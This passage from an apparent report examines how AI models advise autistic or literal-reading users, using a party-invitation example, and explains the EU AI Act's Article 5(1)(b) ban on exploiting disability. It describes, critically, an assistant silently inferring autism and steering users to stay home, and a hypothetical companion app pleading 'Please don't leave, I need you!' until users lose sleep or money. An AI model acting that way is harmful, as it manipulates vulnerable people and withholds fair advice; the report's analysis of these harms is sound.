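In this reply, the assistant doesn't assume that the user dislikes parties, and it makes both choices easy to carry out. It may leave out something important, such as noise, but the user can raise that when answering the question at the end. The question is about the party, so the user doesn't have to explain their autism.

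If the user had chosen "recommendation first" and "short replies" in the settings, the assistant might have written, "Go for an hour if you like Leila's company. Otherwise, decline. Which is closer to how you feel?" These settings make the reply quicker to read without changing its advice. With a slider set to "comforting", the assistant might have written "Stay at home and rest", even to a user who had been hoping for an invitation all year.

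The assistant can be much more useful if the user adds, "I like Leila, but loud rooms exhaust me after an hour. Tell me directly if I'm just making excuses." It could then reply:

"I think you should go, because you like Leila and the problem you describe is the noise. I don't think the noise is just an excuse. I suggest asking her today whether there will be a quiet room, and planning to leave after 45 minutes. You could tell her, 'I can only stay for a short time, but I'd like to come.' If you're already exhausted on Friday, staying at home is a good decision too."

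The user's own words justify the advice here. Someone who has never sought a diagnosis could mention loud rooms and get the same advice. If the user had instead written that they found Leila unpleasant and wanted a quiet weekend, the assistant should help them decline.

If an assistant infers that a user is autistic, perhaps from their long, precise messages, it might tell them, "It's fine to skip the party and protect your energy." The user can't correct an assumption they don't know about. If they aren't autistic and have just moved to a new city, the assistant may have talked them out of meeting people for no good reason.

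### What the EU AI Act forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans one way of treating disabled users differently. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant physical, psychological or financial harm. A company doesn't need to have intended the distortion, because the article covers a system's effect as well as its objective.

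This ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and it covers companies outside the EU that offer their systems in the EU. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems.

The Act uses a definition of disability that covers long-term impairments which, together with barriers in society, can hinder a person's full participation. The definition doesn't mention a diagnosis, so an undiagnosed autistic person could qualify. Someone who reads literally only because they are using a second language would not qualify on grounds of disability. Article 5(1)(a) protects users in general from harmful AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.

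An assistant's character could fall under the ban, but most of the habits this report discusses probably wouldn't. "I'm always here for you" may mislead a literal reader, but a misleading phrase alone doesn't meet the test. A companion app would be more likely to meet it if it identified users who took its pleas literally because of a disability, then told them "Please don't leave, I need you!" until they lost sleep or spent money they couldn't afford. The Commission's non-binding guidelines from February 2025 give a comparable example of a therapeutic chatbot that steers people with mental disabilities towards expensive medical products.

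The cautious advice in the audit is harder to prohibit under the ban. Repeated advice to stay at home could isolate a person, but a regulator would have to show that the system exploited a vulnerability, not just that it relied on a stereotype. The regulator would also have to link the advice to significant harm, which is difficult when someone has many reasons for declining an invitation.

The ban doesn't require an assistant to use plain language, offer settings or respect a request for directness. It also doesn't generally forbid inferring autism from text, though EU data protection law gives special protection to health information, including information that a company infers. A company could comply with Article 5(1)(b) and still give autistic users worse advice than everyone else. To find out, it would have to run the audit's comparison on its own assistant, with and without the words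 "I'm autistic".
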